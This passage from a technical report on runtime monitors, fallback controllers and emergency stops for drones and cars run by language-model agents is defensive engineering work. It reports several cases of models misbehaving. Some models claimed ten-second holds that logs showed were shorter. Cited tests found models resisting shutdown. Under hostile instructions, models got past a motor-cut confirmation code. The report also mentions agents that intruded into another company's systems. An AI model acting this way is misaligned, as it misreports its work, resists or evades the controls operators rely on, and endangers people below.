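Of the other 84 flights, 53 held for less than 8 seconds and 31 for more than 12. Requiring a hold of 8 to 12 seconds would have cut the pass rate from 100% to 24%. Hold time depended mostly on the model. Median holds ranged from 1.9 seconds with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to 18.1 seconds with Claude Opus 5, while the medians for the two autopilots differed by only 0.2 seconds.

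In nine cases, the model announced a ten-second wait in the same message as the command that ended the wait. On real drones, some models called a tool named "hold position". The tool tells the drone to stay where it is, and the call returns immediately, although the tool's description suggested a pause. The models reported holds of about ten seconds, but the server's log showed 2.6 to 5.1 seconds.

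In four simulated flights, the model instead used a tool that waits up to ten seconds for a message from the autopilot. Five of the six calls lasted 10.01 seconds. The waits were accurate because ordinary code timed them, but the total holds were still too long because the model's response time was added. Ramos Silva and Burke plan to add a dedicated waiting tool, a timestamp on every telemetry reading and a duration condition in the scoring.

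### Can the vehicle still finish?

A check at the end of the mission comes too late to save it. While the vehicle is moving, a monitor can check whether the vehicle can still reach its remaining goals without entering a restricted area or running out of energy.

Suppose a drone has visited nine of sixteen survey points and has 45% of its battery left. Each remaining point will use 4%, the flight home 12%, and the operator wants 10% in reserve at landing:

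7 × 4% + 12% + 10% = 50%

The drone cannot finish the survey, although it is flying normally and every command is within its limits. If the monitor detects this now, the operator can choose two points to drop, which reduces the requirement to 42%. In missions that it manages itself, DroneServer sends the drone home at 25%. That rule would take effect after five more points, and the drone would miss the last two, however important they were.

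Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, built a monitor of this kind for simulated cars. It represents a mission as:

**φ = (C, G, R, T)**

C is the set of required checkpoints, G is the goal, R is the set of restricted areas and T is the remaining fuel budget. Before the car carries out a command, the monitor predicts the car's next *H* steps. It accepts the command only if, at every step, the car stays safe and the mission remains possible. Otherwise, a simple controller slows the car and keeps it in its lane.

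They ran 108 drives with each type of monitor and introduced faults into the high-level commands, such as skipping a checkpoint or entering a restricted area:

| Monitor | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Restricted-area violations per drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 0.31 |
| Vehicle safety only (Simplex) | 44% | 0% | 0.31 |
| Current mission state only | 44% | 41% | 0.29 |
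| Predicted safety and mission state | 73% | 59% | 0.15 |

The 95% confidence intervals for the completion rates are about ±9 percentage points, much smaller than the improvement. The monitor that checked only the current state detected many faults but did not raise the completion rate, often because it intervened too late.

Increasing the monitor's lookahead, *H*, from 1 to 4 raised mission completion from 52% to 72% and cut interventions from about 17 per drive to about five. Increasing *H* to 8 raised completion only to 73%. On drives without faults, the monitor wrongly rejected 8% of feasible commands at *H* = 4, 11% at *H* = 6 and 2% at *H* = 8. This erratic pattern suggests that the false-rejection test was small.

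Tsai and Hariri analysed 30 failed drives. In all of them, the simple controller took over but did not save the mission, and in 24, vehicle safety also failed. Detecting that a mission is in trouble is therefore not enough to save it.

The monitor added only 0.08 milliseconds per step, but none of the tests used a language model. The main tests used a rule-based planner, and a smaller test used a learned driving policy, whose completion rate rose from 28% to 75%. The researchers designed the faults around the conditions the monitor checks, so the results do not show how it would handle other kinds of mistakes.

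### Prompting the model to check again

A monitor can also send the model back to work. The swarm system that Iannoli and colleagues built adds a short instruction to the model's context when it detects any of three problems:

- The model treats a task as complete without having checked the drones' state.
- The model keeps making tool calls that achieve nothing.
- The model tries to finish while a drone is still in the air or has its motors armed.

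The instruction tells the model to read the state again and complete the missing steps. The researchers chose these triggers after seeing the same failures repeatedly in early runs.

They then tested six models with ten simulated drones and ten runs per mission. A full success usually required every drone that took part to end the run disarmed and in a landing or return mode. These are the results for the four models that did best overall:

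| Model | Area coverage with a planning tool | Star formation | Irrigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 70% | 0% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20% | 60% | 40% |

Many runs failed at the end. In the coverage mission, GPT-5.2 reached the planned positions in several runs but often did not land and disarm every drone. Grok's success rate would rise from 70% to 100% if runs that achieved the task but ended too early counted as successes. The third trigger is meant to prevent this, so the extra instructions were not enough on their own.

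Iannoli and colleagues conclude that these instructions make the system more robust, but they do not report a comparison with the instructions switched off. They did compare coverage with and without the planning tool, but the pass condition was much weaker without it, requiring one drone to take off and land inside the target area with no collisions. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 20% with the tool to 100% without it, which is poor evidence that it covered the area better without the tool.

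If the model ignores the instruction and stops while a drone is still in the air, ordinary software can order the landing itself.

### What outcome checks miss

Like the command gate, an outcome check finds only the problems that somebody described in advance. A drone that flew low over a crowded playground could still pass the check if it visited all four corners of the square, landed and disarmed. Designers can add conditions that apply to every mission, such as a minimum distance from people, if they can measure that distance.

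Near misses also count as successes if the only condition is that nothing collided. Iannoli and colleagues counted three collisions in GPT-5.2's ten formation runs and two in GLM's. A collision count doesn't distinguish two drones that passed half a metre apart from two that stayed 50 metres apart. Recording the smallest separation, the lowest battery level and the closest approach to the geofence would reveal flights that nearly failed.

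A flight record needs frequent measurements to show whether drones came too close to each other. Two drones that fly towards each other at 5 metres a second close the gap by 10 metres every second. With one reading per second, the record could show them 5 metres apart in two consecutive readings even though they almost touched in between.

The hardest faults to detect are those that affect both the vehicle's sensors and the check. In simulation, software can read the true state of the world. *From Language to Action* (2026) used this to compare robots' actual success with their models' assessment of it. A real drone has only its sensors. Besides the barometer fault described earlier, Ramos Silva and Burke found that the altitude estimate on their PX4 drone drifted while it waited on the ground with its motors armed, and the error carried over into the flight. An agent could accurately report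 that estimate, and a separate program reading the same telemetry would confirm it, even though the drone was at the wrong height.

A second program helps here only if it has a second source of information, such as a laser rangefinder or a camera on the ground. Ramos Silva and Burke traced the barometer fault by comparing the sensor's temperature with the altitude error. A human pilot then confirmed it by flying the drone with pre-cooled electronics.

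## Handing control to a fallback controller

When a monitor detects a fault while the vehicle is moving, something else has to take over the controls. The standard arrangement for this is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. Engineers originally used it to test new controllers on safety-critical equipment and to update control software while the equipment was running, according to Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. It has three parts:

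- The main controller is capable, but nobody has proved that it is safe.
- The fallback controller does less, and may only bring the vehicle to a halt, but it is simple enough to verify.
- The decision module watches the vehicle and switches to the fallback controller while that controller can still keep the vehicle safe.

Engineers have to verify only the fallback controller and the decision module, which suits language models because nobody can prove how one will behave. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda that puts a Simplex layer around vehicles and drones that use such models. On a drone, the agent is the main controller, and the autopilot's hold, return and landing functions can serve as fallbacks. In a car, the main controller might be a vision-language-action model and the fallback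 a short program that brakes.

### The recoverable set

A drone flying at 10 metres a second towards a wall 5 metres away has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time. The decision module therefore needs to check whether the fallback controller could still keep the vehicle safe, not just whether the vehicle is safe now.

Let *x* be the vehicle's state, which includes its position and speed, and let *S* be the set of states that break no safety limit. The recoverable set, *R*, contains the states from which the fallback works. In a simplified form of the definition that Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, use for a wheeled robot:

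**R = {x : if the fallback takes over at x, the vehicle stays in S and settles in E}**

*E* is a small set of resting states, such as hovering almost still. The definition requires both staying in *S* and settling in *E* because a vehicle can do one without the other. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* that a robot can follow its path stably and still hit an obstacle because it swings from side to side.

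Now let *x′* be the state the vehicle will have reached at the next opportunity to switch, if it carries out the main controller's command. The switching condition is:

**If x′ ∈ R, keep the main controller. Otherwise, switch to the fallback now.**

The module tests the predicted state because the fallback can't save the vehicle once it has left *R*. If the prediction is right, the fallback always takes over while the vehicle is still inside *R*.

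For a vehicle with complicated motion, engineers calculate *R* in advance. Jäger and colleagues divided the robot's possible states into small cells and used a computer to check whether the fallback would recover from every point in each cell. This took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the fallback. Sometimes nobody can write equations that cover all the hazards, so Nesti and colleagues gave their rover a safety envelope, which is a set of limits on things like speed and distance from obstacles.

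### How long the decision can take

For a drone flying straight towards an obstacle, the recoverable set is a simple formula. If the drone flies at speed *v*, brakes at *a* and takes time *τ* to detect the problem and switch, it can stop within distance *d* if:

**d ≥ vτ + v² / 2a**

At 10 metres a second, with braking of 4 metres per second squared, the braking itself takes 12.5 metres. The rest depends on the delay:

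| What has to happen before braking starts | Delay | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor on the drone detects the problem and switches | 0.8 s | 20.5 m |
| A model's decision takes effect through DroneServer, ArduPilot | 1.9 s | 31.5 m |
| A model's decision takes effect through DroneServer, PX4 | 4.6 s | 58.5 m |
| A slower language model examines the situation first | 5 s | 62.5 m |

The DroneServer delays are the shortest that Ramos Silva and Burke measured on real aircraft. The same formula limits a drone that can see 30 metres ahead to 12.6 metres a second with a delay of 0.8 seconds, and to 5.3 metres a second with a delay of 5 seconds.

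A monitor that guards against collisions therefore can't wait for a language model. It should also run on the vehicle. A monitor on a server might respond within 0.8 seconds on a good connection, but it would stop working whenever the link failed.

A language model can still monitor for problems that leave more time to respond. If a drone is surveying the wrong field at a safe height, a 5-second delay makes little difference, and the fallback controller can make the drone hover while the operator investigates.

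The monitor's slowest response matters more than its average. Nesti and colleagues note that the graphics processors that speed up neural networks also make the networks' response times vary widely. If a monitor usually takes 0.8 seconds but occasionally takes 2, the drone sometimes needs 32.5 metres to stop instead of 20.5.

Their design avoids this by dividing one chip into two isolated parts. The neural network runs on one side under Linux. The monitor, the fallback, the sensor inputs and the motor outputs are on the other side, which can run an operating system designed to meet deadlines. If the network's output arrives late, the monitor can treat the delay as a fault and switch to the fallback. An attacker who takes over the Linux side does not gain control of the fallback. Both sides still depend on the same chip and its power supply.

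### Choosing a fallback

The best fallback depends on the vehicle and on what has gone wrong.

| Fallback | What must still work | Suitable when | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hover | Motors, position estimate, battery | The agent has stopped responding or has sent a doubtful command | The battery runs down, or the drone drifts if it loses its position |
| Return to launch | As for hovering, with enough charge for the trip | The drone has lost its link or crossed the geofence | It hits something on the way or runs out of power |
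| Land | Motors and height control | The battery is nearly empty or the position estimate has failed | It comes down on people, water or a road |
| Stop in lane | Brakes | The car can no longer trust its view of the road | Another vehicle hits it from behind |
| Pull over | Brakes, steering and a reliable view of the surroundings | The car has a fault that does not affect its view | It steers into something it has not detected |

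Fallbacks that leave the vehicle in a safer place tend to depend on more equipment. A car on the hard shoulder is safer than one stopped in a traffic lane, but to get there it has to find a gap and steer into it. If the camera software has just failed, the car may have to stop where it is.

In missions that DroneServer manages itself, the server orders the drone to return if it crosses the geofence or its battery falls to 25%, and to land if the battery falls to 10%. The autopilot handles a lost link by holding position or returning. If the server restarts, the drone keeps flying its mission, but the server's automatic rules do not work until the server has recovered.

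A fixed battery limit is only a rough substitute for a recoverable set, because the charge needed to return depends on the distance. Suppose a drone uses 1% of its battery for every 100 metres and is 2 kilometres from the launch point when it reaches 25%. It turns back, but after 1.5 kilometres it reaches 10% and lands 500 metres short, on whatever is below. A limit that rises with distance would prevent this.

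### When telemetry is stale

When telemetry is missing or out of date, DroneServer permits commands that reduce the vehicle's energy or recover the vehicle, and refuses commands that add energy or begin new motion. Ramos Silva and Burke call this an energy-direction policy.

The rule doesn't use an estimate of the vehicle's state, so a wrong position can't affect it. Landing reduces height and speed, and holding position adds neither. Returning to launch is harder to justify, since the drone may have to climb and fly a long way. But stale telemetry on the server often means only that the link is bad. The autopilot flies the return, and it may still have a good position estimate. If it doesn't, landing is the better choice.

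The energy rule does not suit every vehicle. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop and hold position, because it stalls if it loses too much speed. A car stopped on a railway crossing has to accelerate to reach safety. For these vehicles, designers need to list the permitted commands for each situation.

### Switching after repeated rejections

A single bad reading does not always justify a switch. In October 2026, Homaei and colleagues published a switching rule for their simulated swarm, whose sensor visits a language model schedules. The system makes a new schedule every 5 seconds, and each of these periods is a slot. A slot counts as rejected if any check fails, either on the sensor reports or on the model's schedule. The fallback takes over when:

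**rejected slots in the last five / 5 > 0.6**

Three rejections give exactly 0.6, so the rule as written requires four. The fallback then stays in control for at least three slots and hands it back only after three clean slots in a row.

This clean period prevents the system from switching back and forth when the number of rejections stays close to the threshold. Suppose the checks reject the first three slots and accept the fourth. After that:

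| Slot | Result | Rejections in the last five | Threshold only | Threshold and clean period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Rejected | 4 | Fallback | Fallback |
| 6 | Clean | 3 | Language model | Fallback |
| 7 | Rejected | 3 | Language model | Fallback |
| 8 | Rejected | 3 | Language model | Fallback |
| 9 | Rejected | 4 | Fallback | Fallback |
| 10 | Clean | 3 | Language model | Fallback |
| 11 | Rejected | 4 | Fallback | Fallback |
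| 12 | Clean | 3 | Language model | Fallback |

With only the threshold, control switches six times in these eight slots. Adding the clean period reduces this to one switch, because there are never three clean slots in a row. Once the language model is back in control, four more slots must fail before the fallback can take over again.

The fallback is a scheduling formula that contains no language model. It gives priority to sensors that have waited a long time and had a lot of data in the last trusted report. It does not use the latest reports because they might be false.

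The fallback prevented much of the data loss caused by an attack. The swarm lost an average of 40 packets of data per run without an attack and 125 with one. When the system rejected the false reports but left the language model in control with old data, the swarm lost 224. Adding the fallback reduced this to 89, with the fallback in control 93% of the time. Homaei and colleagues never ran the fallback for a whole mission without an attack, so their results do not show whether the language model performs better than the fallback when there is no attack.

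An attacker who knows the rule can stay below the threshold. In another test, the attacker made changes so small that the checks rejected fewer than one altered slot in ten, and the fallback ran only 0.7% of the time. An average of 43 packets were lost, barely more than without an attack. But in two of the 30 runs, this attacker caused 47 and 57 more lost packets than a simpler attack did.

The rule would be far too slow to prevent a collision. The fourth rejection comes at least 15 seconds after the first, and a drone flying at 10 metres a second covers at least 150 metres in that time. The delay is acceptable here because the fallback only chooses which sensors to visit, while the drones follow routes fixed in advance.

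### A proof that failed on the real robot

Jäger and colleagues tested their version of Simplex on a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path, as it would have to on a pavement. To cause faults, they reversed the main controller's steering, so the robot turned away from the path until the fallback took over.

They first simulated the robot with the same equations they used in their safety calculation. The decision module looked ahead by one control step, or 0.05 seconds. In 4,000 simulated runs, the robot never broke the limit.

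On the real robot, the same lookahead failed badly. Jäger and colleagues tested three versions of the fallback on three circular paths, which gave nine combinations for each lookahead time:

| Lookahead | Largest deviation in each combination | Combinations that broke the 1 m limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 5.40–11.44 m | 9 of 9 |
| 0.25 s | 1.32–2.31 m | 9 of 9 |
| 0.5 s | up to 1.11 m | 2 of 9 |
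| 0.75 s | 0.42–0.68 m | 0 of 9 |

The equations left out wheel slip and the delay before the motors respond, among other things. The robot therefore moved further in the wrong direction than the module had predicted, and the fallback took over too late. Verification of a fallback applies only to the vehicle described by the equations. Similarly, in the braking example, if a heavy load reduces the drone's braking from 4 to 3 metres per second squared, it needs 24.7 metres to stop instead of 20.5.

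The longer lookahead fixed the problem in these tests, but Jäger and colleagues found the right value by trial and error. No proof supports that value, and wet pavement might require a different one. They suggest adding wheel slip and motor delays to the equations instead.

The decision module was fast enough for the 50-millisecond control step. Over 81,749 decisions, it took 0.028 milliseconds on average and at most 4.13 milliseconds.

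They also used the system to protect a neural network that had learned to drive by imitating a person. In three runs on an urban track, not counting the start and finish, the fallback stepped in about once per run, for roughly a second at most. The robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path. These results are encouraging, but three runs with one network provide little evidence about rare failures.

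The method does not depend on how the main controller works, so it could in principle protect a vehicle that uses a language model. But an agent's command to fly 60 metres north starts a movement that lasts many seconds, so the module would have to keep checking the drone's motion throughout the flight.

### Detecting unfamiliar situations

A decision module based on position and speed does not detect unusual scenes. For example, a driving model might treat traffic lights carried on a lorry as real signals.

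A monitor can detect this using embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts its input. Inputs with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. Engineers can store the embeddings from normal journeys, and the monitor can raise an alarm if a new one is far from all of them. The comparison can be fast because the model does not have to generate any text. Ramos Silva and Burke cite work that tested such monitors on real quadrotors, where an alarm triggered a fallback.

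The alarm can go off when a scene is unfamiliar but harmless, and it can miss dangers in familiar scenes, so it is most useful for triggering a mild response such as slowing down or hovering. Once the drone is hovering safely, there may be time for a slower model to identify the unfamiliar object and recommend what to do next.

### The fallback that dragged a pedestrian

A planned fallback can itself cause harm. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres.

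The engineering firm Exponent examined the collision as part of an investigation that Cruise published in January 2024. Exponent found that the car's software had mistaken the impact for a side collision. The car was programmed to pull over after a side collision because this would normally get it out of the way of traffic. The system did not involve a language model.

Pulling over is a reasonable fallback in many situations, but with a person under the car, any movement was dangerous. In terms of the switching condition, the software wrongly treated the car as inside the recoverable set for pulling over. Staying still would have been much safer, and would not have required the software to identify the type of collision correctly.

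The collision shows that designers have to test a fallback in the situations that trigger it, when the vehicle may be damaged or its sensors blocked, but one collision is not enough to estimate how often pulling over causes harm. A sensible rule would be that after any contact with a person, or with an object it can't identify, the car stays still until a human has checked around and under it.

A simple controller is not automatically safe in research prototypes either, as most of the failed drives that Tsai and Hariri analysed showed.

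### Faults that affect both controllers

A fallback controller is less useful if the same fault can disable both it and the main controller. For illustration, suppose the main obstacle detector and the backup each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same obstacle one time in a million. If they share a sensor that is blocked one time in 10,000, both miss at least one obstacle in 10,000, or at least 100 times as many.

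The real drone with the overheated barometer had this weakness, because a simple fallback set to hold its height would have read the same barometer.

Perception Simplex, an earlier design for cars, gives the backup its own method of detecting obstacles. It uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and a conventional algorithm whose limits engineers can calculate. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, explain that this algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if:

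**y ≥ kx + b**

The constants *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and its settings. If *k* is 0.02 and *b* is 0.1 metres, for example, the car is certain to detect an obstacle 50 centimetres high from 20 metres away. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking of 6 metres per second squared, it can stop within that distance from about 50 kilometres an hour. For an obstacle 30 centimetres high, the detection distance falls to 10 metres and the maximum safe speed to about 33 kilometres an hour. The guarantee holds only below a certain speed and for obstacles above a certain height.

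Safety standards usually prohibit a fallback controller from using information from a neural network. Bansal and colleagues argue that the controller can use this information safely under certain conditions. They trace which functions depend on which others. The network that finds lane markings does not depend on the network that detects obstacles, so a mistake by the obstacle network can't spread to the lane information. The fallback controller can then use the lanes to ignore objects beside the road. However, the two networks may share sensors, and a sensor fault could affect both. The lane network can also misplace the edge of the lane, which might cause the controller to ignore an obstacle ahead.

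### Switching too readily

A decision module that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If only one in 100,000 is a false alarm, the vehicle switches to the fallback controller unnecessarily about once every three hours. This is a nuisance for a hovering drone, but it is dangerous for a car on a motorway if the fallback controller responds by stopping the car, which is the only response available to the one in Perception Simplex.

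It was hard to keep the delivery robot from raising false alarms without also making it miss real hazards. Its decision module estimated how sharply the path curved from nearby points on the route. Noise caused false alarms when the module used only a few points, but it could miss a sharp bend when it used many. In one test on the real robot, the fallback took over for a single control step merely because the navigation software had redrawn the route.

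Bansal and colleagues reduce unnecessary stops by letting the main controller replace a planned action that breaks a safety limit. The backup sends the limit to the main controller and requests a new action. If the new action passes the check, the vehicle carries it out. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

The switching calculation has to include the time this second attempt takes. For a drone at 10 metres a second, an extra 0.1 seconds adds 1 metre to the distance needed, but a 3-second response from a language model adds 30 metres. A drone agent should get a second attempt only if the drone can stop first or has plenty of room.

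A system can also correct the main controller's commands without replacing it. A safety filter makes the smallest change to each command that keeps the vehicle within its limits. A blending controller mixes the main and fallback controllers' commands, giving the fallback more weight as danger increases. Jäger and colleagues chose to switch fully to the fallback because a filter can make the controls jerk back and forth near a limit and a blend is harder to verify. Blending can also be dangerous if the two controllers disagree. If one steers left around a tree and the other steers right, the averaged command steers the vehicle into the tree.

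### Returning control

In their 2025 design, Jäger and colleagues returned control to the main controller after a fixed time if its next command was safe. The fixed time gives the vehicle a chance to settle, but may be too short on a difficult bend and needlessly long on a straight road. In 2026, Jäger and colleagues instead returned control when the robot was close enough to its path and pointing in nearly the right direction. They tried stricter and looser versions of this condition in simulation and found no consistent difference.

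Their robot could also switch fallbacks during a recovery, starting with a slow one that could recover from larger errors and changing to a faster one when that was safe. With a lookahead of 0.5 seconds, this combination was the only one that broke the 1-metre limit, and it did so after switching directly to the faster fallback. Any change of controller can introduce an error, even a change between two verified fallbacks.

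The main controller may still be faulty after the vehicle is stable. If an agent sent a bad command because of hostile text in its conversation, that text is still there after the drone has hovered for a minute. The host application should start a new conversation without it, and after a serious fault a person should approve returning control to the agent.

Even an agent that is working correctly may have out-of-date information after a fallback controller has taken over. Suppose a drone is flying north when the fallback takes over and brings it back to the launch point. The agent may still act as if the drone were halfway to its destination. Before returning control to the agent, the host application should discard any pending tool calls and give the model the drone's current position, its battery level and the reason for the switch.

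The command gate must also reject the agent's movement commands while the fallback is in control. Otherwise, an agent that has not been notified of the switch could send its next waypoint and interrupt the landing.

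## Building an emergency stop that works without the model

A fallback controller takes over only when a monitor detects a fault. A person who notices a problem first needs a way to stop the vehicle even if the model, the host application or the network has failed. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) cites controlled tests in which some models acted against attempts to shut them down, which is another reason to make the stop out-of-band.

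### What still moves after each stop

From mildest to most drastic, the operator's options are:

| Stop | What it does | What still moves |
|---|---|---|
| Agent halt | Ends the loop that requests actions | The vehicle, until it has finished every command it already accepted. Other agents also keep running |
| Revoked permission | Makes the command gate refuse the agent's calls | The vehicle, as above |
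| Hold | Makes a drone hover or a car brake to a standstill | A drone's propellers. A fixed-wing aircraft has to circle |
| Return or landing | Brings the aircraft to the ground | The whole aircraft until it lands, and the propellers until the motors switch off |
| Motor cut | Removes drive power | A drone falls. A car or rover rolls on unless something brakes it |

Revoking permission is more reliable than halting the agent, because it still works if the host application restarts or a second copy of the agent is running. A timer can also revoke permission automatically. On the day of the real flights, Ramos Silva and Burke added a watchdog that withdrew a model's permission if the model took too long to launch. The watchdog ended one attempt by DeepSeek V4 Pro after 40 seconds, while the drone was still on the ground.

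Revoking an agent's permission protects the vehicle only if every command must pass through the gate. Before Ramos Silva and Burke closed off their network, one of their simulators accepted commands from anyone on the internet. An agent with that kind of access to a real autopilot could keep flying the drone after its permission was revoked.

Like a switch to a fallback controller, an order to hold or land should also revoke the agent's ability to send commands, so that the agent cannot interrupt it. A single button can do both while leaving the operator's own commands available. The operator should also be able to order a landing or motor cut without trying milder stops first.

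### Stop categories

The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 divides stops into three categories by what happens to the power:

| Category | Power to the motors | Equivalent on a multicopter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Removed immediately | The drone falls |
| 1 | Kept until the machine has stopped, then removed | The drone lands, then switches off its motors |
| 2 | Kept after the machine has stopped | The drone hovers |

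Under the standards, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Category 2 leaves the machine powered, so a fault could start it moving again. A hover also keeps the vehicle powered, so it only gives the operator time to decide what to do next.

Category 0 suits many ground robots because a robot without power usually comes to rest where it is. Avular's *Emergency stop controller* says that either of the two buttons on top of its Origin One robot cuts all power to the motors, and internal brakes then engage on the front two motors. The sudden deceleration can tip the robot over if it carries a tall load. A robot with no brakes would roll away on a slope. ROBOTIS's *2.3 Emergency Stop Button* describes a robot that stops its drive motors but keeps applying torque so that it does not slide, which resembles category 2.

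A legged robot can fall over if it loses power while standing. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* therefore offers two levels. One cuts power to the joints immediately, as in category 0. The other lets the robot try to stop and sit down before cutting power, as in category 1.

A multicopter has no wings to glide on and stays up only while its propellers turn. If air resistance is ignored, the time *t* it takes to fall from height *h* and its speed *v* when it hits the ground are:

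**t = √(2h/g)  and  v = √(2gh)**

Here *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. A fall from 20 metres takes 2 seconds and ends at about 20 metres a second, or 71 kilometres an hour. A drone that was flying at 5 metres a second also travels about 10 metres forwards as it falls.

Freefly Systems' manual *Emergency procedures* warns that an emergency stop in flight will crash the aircraft, and describes it as a last resort to be used as far from people as possible. The pilot has to hold the on-screen button for 4 seconds or, in manual mode, hold the throttle stick down and to the left for 10 seconds. A drone flying at 5 metres a second and a height of 20 metres would land about 30 metres beyond the point where the pilot first pressed the button, or about 60 metres beyond it with the stick. The pilot would therefore have to start the stop well before the drone reached the edge of a crowd.

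Crashing the aircraft deliberately can still be the best choice. Sentera's *Emergency Stop* lists three cases: a mechanical failure that leaves the aircraft circling and drifting downwind, other air traffic that it cannot otherwise avoid, and an emergency on the ground that prevents the crew from monitoring the flight. Sentera recommends returning to the launch point instead if the aircraft can land there safely.

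Manufacturers use the name "Emergency Stop" for very different actions. In FlytBase's *Drone Controls*, it makes the drone hover and ignore commands from the operator's dashboard. A pilot used to that system who presses the button of the same name on a Freefly aircraft will crash it. Labels such as "Hold", "Land now" and "Cut motors" would be safer.

### The stop chain in DroneServer

DroneServer has a four-level override chain that lets a person stop the aircraft or take control without the model's cooperation. On the server, a client can pause or abort a managed mission, or use an emergency-stop tool to order a landing, a return or a motor cut. The autopilot runs its own safety routine if it loses the link. The safety pilot can take over the flight or switch off the motors with a radio transmitter.

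The safety pilot cut the motors of two real drones by radio. One ran ArduPilot and the other PX4, so the switch worked on both autopilots. But both drones were at short range inside a cage, so the tests provide little evidence about radio interference or how the switch works at a distance. The timings came from video sampled at ten frames a second, which is too coarse to measure the switch's delay precisely.

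The pilot cut the motors with a switch that disarms the drone through the autopilot. The switch works without the model or the server but would probably fail if the autopilot froze. The US Army Research Laboratory built a kill switch that avoids this weakness by giving each drone a separate radio unit that works independently of the flight controller. One operator can disable one or more drones from a ground station with mechanical switches and status lights.

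A stop program on a second computer may still depend on parts of the agent's system. In simulation, ArduPilot accepted several connected clients, but PX4 communicated only with the first. If the agent's server connects first, PX4 may ignore a stop program that connects later. The real drones each carried a small computer running software that routes MAVLink messages, and a stop program that depends on that computer will fail if the computer fails.

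### Confirming a motor cut

DroneServer requires confirmation for a motor cut but not for a landing or return. A mistaken landing usually only ends the flight early, while a mistaken motor cut could destroy the drone and injure somebody below. To confirm a cut, the client has to repeat the request with a single-use code, which the server sends with a warning about the consequences.

Originally, the tool made for cutting the motors required the code, but the emergency-stop tool could also cut them without it. Ramos Silva and Burke found this inconsistency during tests with hostile instructions and fixed it. Designers can avoid such gaps by deciding which calls need confirmation based on what the call does to the vehicle, not the tool's name.

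The code prevents accidental cuts, but the model can read it. In simulated trials with hostile instructions, models with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters both completed the confirmation and cut the motors. The simplest solution is to exclude the motor-cut command from the model's tools, so that only a person can use it. The pilot then confirms the cut by lifting a switch cover or holding down a button, which the model cannot do.

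### Lost links and dead-man timers

An emergency stop button that sends a message only when somebody presses it will not work if the link is down, and the operator may not discover this until the emergency.

A dead-man timer starts stopping the vehicle when too many messages from the operator's console fail to arrive. The console sends these short messages, called heartbeats, at regular intervals. Boston Dynamics uses this method, in which one or more registered devices must keep checking in with the robot. Up to version 3.2 of its software, the robot would not power its motors until someone had set up the timer. Since version 3.3 the robot can run without one, so an operator who upgrades should check that the timer is still in use.

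The timer has to tolerate some lost messages. Suppose the console sends two heartbeats a second and the radio loses each one independently with probability *p*. If the vehicle stops after *k* consecutive losses, the expected number of false stops per hour is about:

**7,200 × (1 − p) × pᵏ**

| Heartbeats lost | Consecutive losses before stopping | Time before stopping | One false stop in about |
|---|---|---|---|
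| 2% | 4 | 2 s | 890 hours |
| 10% | 4 | 2 s | 1.5 hours |
| 10% | 6 | 3 s | 150 hours |

Waiting for six losses makes false stops much rarer, but a drone flying at 5 metres a second covers another 5 metres before the stop triggers. Real losses tend to come in bursts, for example when a drone passes behind a building, so false stops would be more common than the formula predicts.

Heartbeats need sequence numbers so that messages delayed in a queue cannot keep the vehicle running. They should also come from the operator's console, because heartbeats that the host application sends automatically may continue after the agent has frozen or the operator has walked away. A switch that the operator has to hold down is a stronger safeguard because it also shows that somebody is there.

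On a rover, a missed heartbeat can trigger the brakes. On a drone, it should trigger a hold, return or landing, because cutting the motors after a brief loss of signal would make the aircraft fall. A corrupted message can also cause a fall. If one false "cut" message stops the motors for 0.3 seconds and they need another 0.6 seconds to start spinning up, the drone falls about 4 metres before it begins to recover. Requiring several matching messages in a row would prevent most of these accidents, but would slightly delay a real stop.

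A stopped drone may also start moving again without a command. In FlytBase, a low battery or a lost radio link overrides the emergency stop, and the drone resumes operating. This is sensible, since a drone cannot hover forever, but people on the ground should stay clear until the propellers have stopped.

### Processes that outlive the main agent

Halting the planner does not stop other agents from carrying out any tasks it has already given them, autopilots from following any routes it has uploaded, or any programs it has scheduled from running later.

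One remedy is to give every delegated process a short-lived permission that only the main agent or the operator can renew. If permissions last 30 seconds, the gate stops accepting their commands within 30 seconds of a halt. A drone flying at 5 metres a second could cover 150 metres in that time, and a mission stored on its autopilot would continue for longer. The stop console must therefore also send a hold or landing order directly to each vehicle.

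To do that, the console needs an up-to-date list of the vehicles and who controls each one. Perez describes what can happen without such a list. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI identified the agents as its own four days later.

The console should check telemetry to see that each drone has slowed to a hover or is descending, because a successful stop message doesn't prove that the vehicle stopped. It should keep an alarm active for any vehicle that doesn't respond, and the operator can then choose a more drastic stop for that vehicle alone.

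When the operator releases the stop, the vehicle should not move until a person gives a new order. In FlytBase, a reactivated drone keeps hovering until the operator decides whether to resume the mission or bring it back.

### Who may press the button?

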